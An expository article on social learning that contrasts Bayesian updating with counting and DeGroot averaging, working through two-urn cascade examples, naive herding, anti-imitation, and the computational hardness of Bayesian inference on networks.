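# Counting Others' Choices Versus Bayesian Updating: Rules of Thumb in Social Learning and the Experimental Evidence for DeGroot Averaging

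## Background: learning from what other people choose

Social learning means forming or changing beliefs by watching what other people do, seeing how their choices turn out, or talking with them. People rely on it when they pick a restaurant, a school or a medical treatment, and very often they see only the choice, not the reason for it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, mentions patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused the same organs. Such a patient has some evidence of her own, say a doctor's opinion of the kidney, and she knows that several people refused it, but not why. One may have seen a worrying test result, another may have been too ill to travel, and the rest may have copied those two. She has to decide how much weight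 to give the refusals against her own doctor's opinion.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief given evidence, gives an exact answer if she knows enough to apply it. If she is short of time or information, she may count the refusals instead, or adopt roughly the average of the opinions around her.

People also follow others for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) list punishment of those who deviate, the practical benefit of doing what everyone else does (such as driving on the same side of the road) and a preference for conformity. To isolate how people use evidence, economists need a task in which a person gains only by being right.

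### The two-urn task and Bayes' rule

One such task uses two urns. Urn A holds two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B holds one *a* and two *b*. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and keeps the result hidden. Each participant draws one ball from the chosen urn, looks at it privately, puts it back, and guesses which urn it came from. A correct guess earns money. Anderson and Holt (1997) ran a task of this kind in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, with participants announcing their guesses one after another.

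The *state* is the unknown fact that people try to guess, here the urn in use. A participant's *private signal* is imperfect evidence about the state, here the ball she draws, which only she sees. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to a state before taking the evidence into account, which is 1/2 for each urn because of the coin toss. Her *posterior* is the probability she gives to it after updating on the evidence by Bayes' rule.

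The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable the evidence is under one state than under the other. An *a* ball is drawn with probability 2/3 from urn A and 1/3 from urn B, so its likelihood ratio in favour of A is 2. For a *b* ball the ratio is 1/2.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a state are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a probability of 2/3 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1. In this form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives it, the rule is a single multiplication:

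posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

A participant starts from odds of 1 to 1. If she draws an *a*, she multiplies by 2, so her posterior odds are 2 to 1 in favour of urn A, a probability of 2/3. If she learns of another *a* draw, she multiplies by 2 again and reaches 4 to 1, or 4/5. An *a* and a *b* together give 2 × 1/2 = 1, which returns her to even odds.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the draws are independent once the urn is fixed, which they are because each participant returns the ball before the next one draws. Outside the laboratory, this condition is easy to overlook. In People v. Collins, a Los Angeles robbery trial of the 1960s, a mathematician multiplied the assumed frequencies of several features of the suspects, including 1 in 10 for a black man with a beard and 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, and got 1 in 12 million. The Supreme Court of California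 reversed the conviction. Men with beards often have moustaches too, so the second feature added much less evidence than the multiplication implied. The same problem arises when people have watched one another choose, because their choices are not independent either.

### Choices made in sequence

In 1992 two papers worked out what Bayes' rule implies when people choose one after another and each sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. In the basic model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, people decide in a fixed order whether to adopt or reject something that is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each person has one private signal, and all the signals are equally accurate. Everyone uses Bayes' rule and knows that the others do too. The two-urn task has the same structure, with guesses of A and B in place of adopting and rejecting.

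Ann sees only her own ball, so she guesses A if she drew an *a* and B if she drew a *b*. Anyone who hears her guess knows what she drew.

Suppose Ann guesses A. Bob can then reason as if he had seen her draw an *a* ball. If he also drew an *a*, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of A, so he guesses A. If he drew a *b*, the two draws cancel out, A and B are equally likely, and in the model he tosses a coin.

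Carol hears two guesses of A. Ann certainly drew an *a*. Bob probably did too, although he may have drawn a *b* and let the coin decide. To weigh this evidence, Carol needs the probability of the two guesses under each urn. If the urn is A, Ann guesses A with probability 2/3, and Bob then does the same with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6, so the probability of both guesses is 5/9. If the urn is B, the same steps give 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5/2, which makes the two guesses stronger evidence for A than one *a* ball (a ratio of 2) but weaker than two (a ratio of 4).

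Now suppose Carol's own ball is a *b*. Her posterior odds are 5/2 × 1/2, or 5 to 4 in favour of urn A, which is a probability of 5/9. She does best to guess A, against her own evidence. Working through every case gives the following:

| Guesses of Ann and Bob | Carol's ball | Probability of urn A | Carol's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | *a* | 5/6 | A |
| A, A | *b* | 5/9 | A |
| One of each | *a* | 2/3 | A |
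| One of each | *b* | 1/3 | B |
| B, B | *a* | 4/9 | B |
| B, B | *b* | 1/6 | B |

When Ann and Bob disagree, their guesses cancel out and Carol has only her own ball to go on, as Ann did. When they agree, Carol's ball makes no difference to her guess. She is then in an *information cascade*, a run of choices in which each person does best to ignore their private signal and follow earlier choices.

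### Why choices inside a cascade carry no new information

Carol would have guessed A whichever ball she drew, so the next person, Dan, learns nothing about her ball from her guess. The likelihood ratio of that guess is 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Like Carol, Dan has two informative guesses and one ball of his own to go on, and he too guesses A. So does everyone after him. When ten people in a row have guessed A, the odds from their guesses are still 5 to 2. An observer who took the ten guesses for ten independent *a* draws would put the odds at 1,024 to 1.

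Cascades begin quickly. With these urns, the chance that none has started is 2/9 after two people and about 1 in 1,800 after ten. Cascades are also often wrong. By the formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues derived, the eventual chance of a correct cascade in the two-urn task is 5/7, or about 71 percent, compared with 67 percent for a person who ignored everyone else and relied on her own ball. If people could see all the earlier balls instead of the guesses, those late in the sequence would be almost certain which urn was in use. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that watching choices yields less than half of the possible gain in accuracy, whatever the quality of the private signals.

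The order of the draws therefore matters a great deal. If the first four draws are *a*, *a*, *b*, *b*, everyone ends up guessing A, but the same draws in reverse order lead everyone to guess B.

A cascade rests on little evidence, so a little contrary evidence can upset it. If the experimenter draws a *b* ball in full view after a hundred guesses of A, the public odds on A fall from 5:2 to 5:4. The next person still guesses A if she draws an *a* ball, but if she draws a *b* ball, her odds are 5:8 and she guesses B, so her guess depends on her own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed this fragility in 1992 because it could explain why fashions and mass behaviour sometimes collapse after a small shock. By contrast, a taste for conformity would tend to make a crowd harder to move the longer it lasted.

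The companion paper, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), opens with an example in which a hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. The prior probability that restaurant A is better is 51 percent, and each person has a private signal of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so the prior tips the balance and she also goes to A. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and goes to A too. All hundred eat at A, although their pooled evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. The second person chooses correctly for herself, but those behind her lose the evidence she had, a harm Banerjee called a "herd externality".

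In Banerjee's formal model, unlike the urn example, the options are all the points on a line, only one of them pays, and some people have no signal, though others cannot tell who they are. Herds still form, even though a wide range of possible actions prevents cascades in most settings. If Carol had to announce her exact probability for urn A, for example, she would say 5/6 with an *a* ball and 5/9 with a *b* ball, and Dan could tell which she had drawn. Banerjee's model is an exception because a near miss pays nothing, so a person gains nothing by shifting slightly away from a choice that may be exactly right.

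### Two shortcuts, and the idea of bounded rationality

Carol's calculation is difficult. She has to work out what Bob would have guessed with each ball, which depends on what he inferred from Ann's guess. She also has to know that guesses based on reasoning like hers stop being informative from her own turn onward. The calculation is much harder on a network, where people see only some of their acquaintances' opinions.

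Someone who uses the *counting heuristic* chooses the option supported by more signals or choices, whether observed or inferred, regardless of how informative each one is. Someone who uses *DeGroot averaging*, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, updates her opinion each round to a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' last opinions, with weights that stay fixed. Her neighbours are the people linked to her in the network. Neither rule requires her to consider how others formed their opinions.

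Both belong to the study of *bounded rationality*, a term that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced in 1957. Simon (2008), *Rationality, bounded*, defines it as rational choice that takes into account the limits of the decision-maker's knowledge and computational capacity. Simon used chess as an example. A player following the full method of game theory would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, yet people play chess, some of them very well. Simon wanted to know what procedures they use instead.

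### What people should infer, what they do, and how well it works

Three questions about these rules are easy to confuse: what a person should infer from the choices she sees, which rule she actually follows, and how well that rule performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* makes a related distinction between normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories, and uses arithmetic to explain it. The axioms of arithmetic determine which sums are correct, but they do not describe how a child adds and would make poor teaching material.

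Carol's correct inference depends on what she knows about the others as well as on the urns. The answer of 5/9 assumes that Bob reasons by Bayes' rule. If she knows that Bob guesses at random, his guess carries no information, Ann's guess and Carol's own *b* ball offset each other, and the correct probability is 1/2. A participant in an experiment may have good reason to doubt the people ahead of her, so a departure from the textbook answer is not necessarily a mistake.

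It is also hard to tell from her guess which rule she followed. If she draws a *b* ball after two earlier guesses of A, she will choose A whether she is a careful Bayesian, merely counts two A's against one *b*, or dislikes standing out. To learn which rule people follow, experimenters have to find situations in which the rules lead to different choices.

How well a rule performs is a separate question, and the answer can differ for the individual and the group. When Bob's ball contradicts Ann's guess, he is as likely to be right if he follows his own ball as if he tosses a coin. If everyone in that position followed their own ball, each pair of matching guesses that starts a cascade would reveal two matching balls, and cascades would be right 4/5 of the time instead of 5/7. If Carol draws a *b* after two guesses of A, following her own ball lowers her probability of being right from 5/9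 to 4/9, but it lets Dan infer what she drew. In a long line of people who all followed their own ball, each would be right only two times in three, while anyone who watched the whole line and reasoned by Bayes' rule would be almost certain which urn it was.

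## When a count of choices agrees with Bayes' rule, and when it does not

When everyone in a line guesses according to their own ball, each guess reveals one draw. An observer who counts the guesses and picks the urn with more of them will therefore name the more probable urn, as a Bayesian would. This works in the two-urn task because the signals are independent and equally strong, and neither urn is favoured in advance.

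### Why counting works in the symmetric task

Suppose that every private signal points to the true state with the same probability *p* > 1/2, whichever state is true. In the two-urn task, *p* is 2/3. An *a* signal has a likelihood ratio of *p*/(1 − *p*) in favour of urn A, and a *b* signal has the inverse ratio, so one *b* cancels one *a*. If the prior odds are even and the signals are independent, the posterior odds in favour of urn A are *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power of the number of *a* signals minus the number of *b* signals.

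The result is easier to read in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale instead of multiplying:

log-odds of A = (number of *a* signals − number of *b* signals) × log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The log-odds are positive when A is more probable, zero when A and B are equally likely, and negative when B is more probable. The second factor is a positive constant, so the sign depends only on which signal has the higher count. Someone who counts can therefore make the Bayesian choice without knowing whether *p* is 0.51 or 0.99.

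Under Bayes' rule, how confident she should be in this setting depends on the two counts only through their difference, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out. With the two urns, two *a* balls and no *b* give odds of 4 to 1 for urn A, and so do 102 *a* balls and 100 *b*, so the probability of urn A is 80 percent in both cases. Someone who took the share of *a* balls as her probability would say 100 percent in the first case and 50.5 percent in the second. The right answer also depends on *p*. A lead of two signals gives a probability of 0.52 if each signal is 51 percent accurate and 0.9999 if each is 99 percent accurate.

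### Signals of unequal strength

Suppose instead that urn A holds six *a* balls and one *b*, and urn B holds five *a* and two *b*. Anderson and Holt used urns like these to tell counters from Bayesians in the laboratory. An *a* ball has a probability of 6/7 under urn A and 5/7 under urn B, so its likelihood ratio for A is only 6/5. A *b* ball has probabilities of 1/7 and 2/7, a ratio of 1/2. Both urns contain mostly *a* balls, so drawing an *a* is weak evidence for urn A, while drawing a *b* is fairly strong evidence for urn B.

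On the log scale, an *a* adds 0.18 to the log-odds of A and a *b* subtracts 0.69. About 3.8 *a* balls are needed to balance a single *b*:

| Balls drawn | Odds of urn A | Probability of urn A | Choice by Bayes' rule | Choice by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 *a*, 0 *b* | 1.20 | 0.55 | A | A |
| 1 *a*, 1 *b* | 0.60 | 0.38 | B | Tie |
| 2 *a*, 1 *b* | 0.72 | 0.42 | B | A |
| 3 *a*, 1 *b* | 0.86 | 0.46 | B | A |
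| 4 *a*, 1 *b* | 1.04 | 0.51 | A | A |

With three *a* balls and one *b*, the count favours urn A by three to one, yet urn B is more probable.

More draws do not make the counter more accurate. After a single draw, counting and Bayes' rule lead to the same guess, which is right 57 percent of the time. After five independent draws, the Bayesian is right 65 percent of the time and the counter 56 percent. With many draws, *a* balls outnumber *b* balls whichever urn is in use, so the counter almost always says A and her accuracy falls towards 50 percent, while the Bayesian's rises towards 100 percent. The Bayesian says A when the share of *a* balls is above about 79 percent, which lies between the 86 percent in urn A and the 71 percent in urn B, whereas the counter says A whenever the share is above 50 percent.

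The same problem arises when people's signals differ in accuracy. Suppose one person's signal is 90 percent accurate and her friends' signals are each 60 percent accurate. Her signal has a likelihood ratio of 9 and each of theirs has a ratio of 1.5. If five friends disagree with her, their combined ratio is 7.6 and she is still more likely to be right. If a sixth friend also disagrees, the ratio rises to 11.4 and the friends are more likely to be right. A count that gave her signal 5.4 votes would get both cases right, but such a count is Bayes' rule in log-odds, and it requires knowing how accurate everyone's signal is.

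### Unequal priors

A counter also goes wrong if one state was more probable from the start. Suppose the experimenter rolls a die and uses the original urn A (two *a* balls and one *b*) if it shows one to four, and the original urn B otherwise. The prior odds are then 2 to 1 in favour of A, the same odds that one *a* ball would give if the urns were equally likely. The counter can correct for this by adding one *a* ball to her count before she begins.

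A prior probability of 9/10 for urn A is as strong as the evidence from slightly more than three *a* balls. After three *b* balls in a row, A still has a probability of 53 percent, and a fourth lowers it to 36 percent. Someone who counted balls and ignored the prior would switch to urn B after the first *b*, when A still had a probability of 82 percent. A prior very close to 50 percent, such as the 51 percent in Banerjee's restaurant example, matters only when the signals are tied.

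Holt and Anderson (1996), in *Classroom Games*, describe a heuristic that agrees with Bayes' rule and that students can discover for themselves. Students count the balls in the urns and adjust the numbers to reflect the priors. With even priors and an *a* drawn, two of the three *a* balls are in urn A, so the probability of A is 2/3. If urn A is twice as likely as urn B, students can imagine a second copy of urn A. The two copies then hold two *b* balls in total, the same number as urn B, so a *b* draw makes the urns equally likely. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same answer, 2 × 1/2 = 1.

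### Twelve people who all choose A

In all these examples the observer knew the signals. If she sees only choices, she also has to work out how many signals the choices reflect.

Suppose that, with the symmetric urns and even priors, twelve people guess A in turn, each after hearing the earlier guesses. Suppose also that they all reason correctly and that anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own ball instead of tossing a coin. Ann's and Bob's guesses then reveal two *a* balls. Everyone from Carol onwards is in a cascade, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 for urn A, a probability of 0.80.

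An observer who took the guesses for twelve independent draws would arrive at odds of 4,096 to 1, or a probability of 0.9998.

The mistake would often do no harm, because both observers would bet on urn A. But suppose the observer also has a private signal in favour of urn B that is 90 percent accurate, which gives a likelihood ratio for A of 1/9. The correct odds on A fall to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31, and she should bet on urn B. If she treats the guesses as independent, she calculates odds of 455 to 1 and bets on A, so her chance of being right is 31 percent instead of 69 percent. She would switch to B only if her signal were more than 99.97 percent accurate, although any accuracy above 80 percent should be enough.

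If the twelve people had guessed in separate rooms, the correct probability would have been 0.9998. The same number of people chose A in both cases, so an observer also needs to know who saw whose guesses to tell which probability is correct.

### Three meanings of "counting"

"Counting" can mean three procedures. *Tallying signals* means comparing the number of *a* and *b* balls that one has seen or inferred. *Tallying choices* means comparing the number of people who chose each option, with one's own signal as one more vote. Both are forms of the counting heuristic. *Adding up choices as if they were independent* means applying Bayes' rule as though each choice were a new private signal of known strength. This is a case of *redundancy neglect*, the mistake of treating choices or reports that rest on shared information as independent evidence.

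The difference between the last two shows up when an observer's own signal is unusually strong. In the table below, people have guessed A one after another, as in the twelve-person example, and the observer's own signal favours urn B. The numbers in brackets are probabilities of urn A.

| Guesses of A | Accuracy of her own signal | Bayes' rule | Tallying choices | Adding up choices as independent |
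|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | A (0.67) | A | A (0.67) |
| 2 | 90% | B (0.31) | A | B (0.31) |
| 12 | 67% | A (0.67) | A | A (0.9995) |
| 12 | 90% | B (0.31) | A | A (0.998) |

A person who counts choices goes with the majority in every row, because she gives her own signal one vote however good it is. She gets the second row right and the fourth wrong. Someone who correctly inferred two *a* signals from the guesses, but then only counted signals, would also choose A in every row, because she would count two against one.

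When the observer's signal is an ordinary ball, as in the first and third rows, all the methods lead to A.

### Naive inference

In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) formally model the habit of adding up choices. A naive person in their model believes that each earlier choice reflects only the chooser's private signal, overlooking that earlier people also learned from those before them. Otherwise, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and does what is best given those beliefs. Eyster and Rabin interpret her error as a lapse of attention rather than a considered belief that other people ignore one another.

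If a hundred people in a row go to restaurant A, a rational diner infers only two private signals in its favour, while a naive diner infers a hundred. In the standard two-option task, they still make the same choices and differ only in confidence. A rational diner who sees 98 of 100 people choose A is no more convinced than one who sees four of six do so. Naive diners grow certain in the long run, even if private signals are so poor that the crowd is wrong nearly half the time.

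The two kinds of people come apart in behaviour when everyone announces an exact probability. Eyster and Rabin studied a version in which signals can have any strength, from worthless to almost conclusive. A rational person needs only the latest announcement, since it already includes all the earlier signals, and she combines it with her own. On the log scale:

rational announcement = previous announcement + own signal

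naive announcement = sum of all previous announcements + own signal

Bob makes no error, because Ann had nobody to learn from. Carol makes the first error by adding Ann's announcement to Bob's, which already contains Ann's signal, so she counts that signal twice. The fourth person counts it four times, once from Ann, once from Bob and twice from Carol. The count doubles with each further person, so the tenth gives Ann's signal 256 times the weight of their own. From Bob onward, Ann's signal carries half of the total weight in each person's sum.

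A short calculation shows how quickly this can lead people astray. Suppose that the first two signals happen to be as strong as an *a* ball and the next four as strong as a *b* ball:

| Person | Signal favours | Rational probability of A | Naive probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | B | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 4 | B | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 5 | B | 0.33 | 0.996 |
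| 6 | B | 0.20 | 0.99998 |

Four signals in a row point to B, and the naive group becomes more convinced of A.

With rational people, such confident errors are rare in any setting. Starting from even odds, a Bayesian comes to believe a false state with 99 percent confidence at most about 1 percent of the time. In the announcement model, rational people always learn the truth eventually. Naive people always become certain too, but they can become certain of the false state, as they did in about 11 percent of sequences in Eyster and Rabin's main simulation. By the tenth person, 11 percent of naive announcements put the probability of the true state at 5 percent or less, compared with 0.2 percent of rational ones. *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) fills a gap in the original proof that naive people always become certain, without changing the conclusion.

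Overconfidence of this kind can make watching others worse than ignoring them. If the true state is scored as 1 and the false one as 0, and the loss from an announcement is the fourth power of its distance from the truth, a person who always says 1/2 loses 1/16. Naive people lose about 1/9 on average in the long run, because roughly one sequence in nine ends in certainty about the wrong state, where the loss is 1. They still gain from watching if the loss is the square of the distance, which penalizes extreme errors less relative to moderate ones.

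The harm from naivety depends on what people can see. If each person sees only the one before her, a naive person behaves exactly like a rational one, because she sees no earlier announcements to count again. Eyster and Rabin stress that the harm comes from giving early signals far more weight than later ones. A person could make that mistake even if she trusted others too little overall.

### When an earlier choice should count against an option

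When people move in single file, the rational rule is to follow the latest announcement. Eyster and Rabin (2014), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, argue that in most natural settings outside the single-file case, rational people must "anti-imitate" some of those they observe. To anti-imitate someone is to become less confident in a state when that person is more confident in it, with everyone else's announcements held fixed.

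The smallest case has four people. Ann announces a probability of 5/6 for urn A. Bob and Carol hear her but not each other, and each announces 2/3. Dan hears all three and has no signal of his own.

Ann's odds on urn A are 5 to 1, and Bob's and Carol's are 2 to 1. Bob and Carol each started from Ann's 5 and ended at 2, so each of their private signals must have had a likelihood ratio of 2/5. Dan should therefore multiply 5 × 2/5 × 2/5, which gives odds of 4 to 5 and a probability of 4/9. He should lean towards urn B, even though everyone he has heard thinks A more likely. A naive Dan would multiply 5 × 2 × 2 and put the probability of A at 95 percent.

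Dan can reach the correct answer by multiplying Bob's odds by Carol's and dividing by Ann's, because Bob's and Carol's odds both already include her signal. On the log scale, he adds Bob's and Carol's log odds and subtracts Ann's. If Ann had announced 2/3 and the others had still said 2/3, Dan's probability for A would have been 2/3 instead of 4/9. Ann's higher announcement lowers his probability for A because it implies that Bob and Carol saw evidence against A.

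The 2013 manuscript of Eyster and Rabin's paper includes a more familiar example. A tourist sees locals queueing outside a café and later learns that the local newspaper gave it the top rating. If she assumes that the locals read the newspaper and share her tastes, she should think less of the café when the review is better than she would have guessed. Part of the queue is then due to the rating, so the queue is weaker evidence that the locals' own experience of the café was good.

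Larger groups call for more subtraction. Suppose people move three at a time, each seeing everyone in earlier rounds but not the others in her own, and all six people in the first two rounds announce 60 percent for A. Each first-round signal has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the three together give 3.375. A second-round person who knows this and still says 60 percent must have a private signal with a ratio of 1.5/3.375, or 4/9. Multiplying the ratios for all six signals gives odds of 8 to 27, so the probability of A is about 23 percent, even though all six people announced 60 percent.

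In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (2015), Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker reduced the problem to arithmetic. Each participant received a number and tried to report the sum of her own number and those of everyone in earlier rounds. Each round had four people, so a third-round participant should add up the second-round reports, subtract three times the sum of the first-round reports, and add her own number. From that round on, more participants added up everything than followed the correct rule.

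Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) consider it unrealistic that people would fully discount the redundancy in what their neighbours do, and following the crowd even a little too much can lead people badly wrong. Eyster and Rabin prove that if nobody anti-imitates, and people treat their recent predecessors as two independent signals when they amount to only one, society has some chance of becoming certain of the wrong state. Giving extra weight to one's own signal does not remove this risk.

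Their extended example concerns doctors who see what earlier doctors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered. A good medicine cures 20 percent of patients and a bad one 10 percent. One recovery has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the medicine being good, and one failure a ratio of 8/9, so it takes six failures to outweigh a recovery. If each doctor has a one-in-three chance of seeing any further patient, a bad medicine that catches on will be prescribed by about 2,100 doctors on average before one rejects it. A rational doctor must abandon it after six failures of her own, because nearly all the others were copying. A naive doctor who saw 700 colleagues adopt the medicine would keep prescribing it even after hundreds of her patients had died.

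Even a bare majority can mislead if people differ in how much they know. Eyster and Rabin cite work by Steven Callander and Johannes Hörner on observers who cannot tell the order in which people chose. If four diners sit in restaurant A and one in restaurant B, the one in B may well be a local who arrived last and had good reason to ignore the crowd. In that case, an uninformed newcomer does better to choose B.

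All these corrections assume that earlier people properly used what they saw. If Bob and Carol had ignored Ann, their announcements would have reflected only their own signals. Dan should then have multiplied all three sets of odds, and the naive answer of 95 percent would have been correct.

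## Why people with limited time or information might count

Dan could subtract Ann's evidence only because he knew that Bob and Carol had heard her and had used what they heard correctly. On a larger network, he would need to know this about everyone whose opinion might have reached him. Several arguments suggest that he might reasonably count instead, but they do not all support the same shortcut.

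### The cost of the full calculation

Suppose Dan hears Bob and Carol every day. Bob hears Eve and Frank, and Carol hears Frank and Grace. Everyone has drawn one ball from the original urns and announces an exact probability for urn A each day. On the first day, each announcement reveals the speaker's ball. On the second day, Bob's announcement also reflects Eve's and Frank's balls, and Carol's also reflects Frank's and Grace's.

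If Bob's announcement has not changed since the first day, Eve's and Frank's balls must cancel out. If Carol's odds on A have meanwhile risen fourfold, Frank and Grace must both have drawn an *a*. Dan can then work out that Eve drew a *b*, so the three balls together are worth one *a*. If he just added up the two changes, he would count Frank's ball twice and get two *a*'s. If neither announcement has changed, Dan cannot tell whether Eve, Frank and Grace hold *a*, *b*, *a* or *b*, *a*, *b*, and he has to weigh both possibilities.

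This network comes from *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017), which also describes a general method for finding the Bayesian answer. A person lists every combination of signals that the group might hold and crosses out those that conflict with what she has observed. To do so, she must know what each neighbour would have guessed under each combination. That depends on which combinations the neighbour would still have thought possible, which depends on what the neighbour's own neighbours would have guessed. She must also be sure that everyone else reasons the same way. With two kinds of ball, each extra person roughly quadruples the upper bound on the number of steps, so ten extra people multiply it by more than a million.

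The Bayesian choice is easy to work out in the first two rounds, even if people announce only a guess. In the first round, each person guesses what her own ball suggests. In the second, she adds the log-likelihood ratios of her neighbours' balls to her own. If the signals are equally strong and the prior is even, counting the first-round guesses gives the Bayesian choice.

From the third round onwards, the guesses overlap, and Hazła and colleagues proved that finding the correct one is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also give fast methods for thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found one.

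Their proof builds a network from a map puzzle, which is to find a small set of towns that includes at least one end of every road. One person stands for each town and has a private signal, 1 or 0. Another person stands for each road, hears from the people who stand for the towns at its two ends, and guesses 1 if either has the signal 1. An observer hears every road person guess 1, so the towns with the signal 1 must include an end of every road. Her correct belief depends on how small such a set can be. If she could always find her correct guess quickly, she could also solve the puzzle quickly.

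Even a rough answer is hard to compute, because in these networks it is NP-hard to tell whether the correct probability is close to 0 or close to 1. The same four researchers strengthened this result in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018), which showed that the task is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

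### What the hardness results mean for small groups

These proofs concern the worst case. They use specially designed networks, and the combinations of signals that make the problem hard become exponentially less likely as the network grows. Hazła and colleagues left open whether the problem is hard in typical cases.

The calculation is easy for a computer when the group is small. Dan and the five people around him, for example, can hold only 64 combinations of balls. It is also easy for some large groups. If each person directly observes everyone who influences her, even indirectly, the number of steps grows only with the square of the group's size. This is true of a committee in which everyone hears everyone, and of a line in which each person hears all the earlier guesses. Carol's problem in the two-urn task is therefore easy for a computer. It is still hard for a person to solve in her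 head within a minute, but a proof about large networks doesn't measure that difficulty.

The result about approximate answers is also a reason to doubt counting. Counting is fast, so if no fast method comes close to the Bayesian answer on every network, counting must be far from it on some. The hardness results give people a reason to use a shortcut on complicated networks, but that shortcut could just as well be copying one trusted friend as counting.

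### Not knowing how accurate people are or who saw whom

A person often lacks the facts that Bayes' rule requires. She may not know how accurate other people's signals are, the order in which they chose, or who was watching. She can count their choices without knowing any of this. In the symmetric task, however, the correct choice does not depend on the signals' accuracy.

A Bayesian can also handle missing facts by giving each possibility a prior probability. Suppose an observer learns that twelve people chose A, but not whether they chose in a line or in separate rooms, and she thinks both are equally likely. In separate rooms, all twelve must draw an *a*, which has a probability of 0.008 if the urn is A and about 2 in a million if it is B. In a line where people with balanced evidence follow their own ball, two *a* balls at the start are enough, which has a probability of 4/9 if the urn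 is A and 1/9 if it is B.

Averaging over the two arrangements gives a likelihood ratio of 4.07 and a probability of 0.80 for urn A, almost the same as if she knew they had chosen in a line. This is because unanimity is so unlikely when people choose in separate rooms that she can be 99 percent sure there was a line. If she also has a private signal for urn B that is 90 percent accurate, she should follow it, whereas counting choices would lead her to choose A.

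She had only two arrangements to consider, but there are 2<sup>66</sup> ways to draw links among twelve people, more than 70 billion billion. A full treatment would also need a prior over the accuracy of each signal and over how each person reasons. Her answer can depend on her priors. If she had initially thought a line only 1 percent likely, the likelihood ratio would have been 10.8, and she should have chosen A despite her own signal. A Bayesian can replace the missing facts with assumptions, but that gives her more to calculate, and someone with different assumptions may choose differently.

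### Remembering only the latest opinions

In the example with Bob and Carol, Dan had to remember what they said on the first day to interpret what they said on the second. On a large network, the amount that a full Bayesian must remember grows rapidly (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, 2026). People rarely keep track of who told what to whom.

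In *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning*, a working paper that led to a 2018 journal article, Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2015) asked what rule a person would follow if forgetting were her only departure from Bayes' rule. In their model, each person receives a new private signal every period and sees the probabilities her neighbours held in the previous period. Under *imperfect recall*, she treats those probabilities as a full summary of what her neighbours know and ignores how her neighbours arrived at them.

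The model places three further restrictions on how she combines opinions:

- Renaming the states makes no difference.
- If a neighbour's probability for a state rises, so does hers.
- Her relative probabilities for any two states depend only on what people believe about those two, and not on their views of a third. This matters only when there are at least three states.

Bayesians satisfy all three in this setting under fairly general conditions. Together with imperfect recall, the restrictions lead to a single family of rules:

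new log-odds = log-likelihood ratio of the new signal + weighted sum of her own and her neighbours' last log-odds

The weights are positive but need not add up to one. When they do, the sum is a weighted average of log-odds. Suppose a person holds odds of 2 to 1 for urn A, her two neighbours hold 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, and she weights all three equally. Averaging the log-odds means taking the cube root of 2 × 4 × 1, which gives odds of 2 to 1. If she then draws an *a*, her odds double to 4 to 1.

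Applying DeGroot averaging to probabilities is different from averaging log-odds. The average of these three probabilities is 0.66, close to the 0.67 that corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, but the two rules can differ sharply. If one neighbour is certain that a state is false, a person who averages log-odds must also rule it out, while one who averages probabilities still gives it some chance. Molavi and colleagues describe DeGroot averaging as a double departure from Bayesian reasoning because it violates the restriction about third states.

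How well the log-odds rule works depends on its weights. If they are so large that discussion strengthens views people already share, the group can become certain of a false state. If they are so small that discussion always weakens shared views, people remain uncertain forever. Between these cases, everyone eventually learns the truth if the group's signals can jointly distinguish the states and information can travel from anyone to anyone else. The weights fall between these cases if each person keeps the shared opinion when she and her neighbours all agree, as she does when her weights add up to one.

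Oukaci and colleagues extend this result to groups whose members use different rules and change them over time. But learning requires people to interpret their own evidence correctly. In *Contagious Misinterpretations*, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) show that when people also adopt one another's interpretations of the evidence, a group can agree on a hypothesis it would otherwise have rejected.

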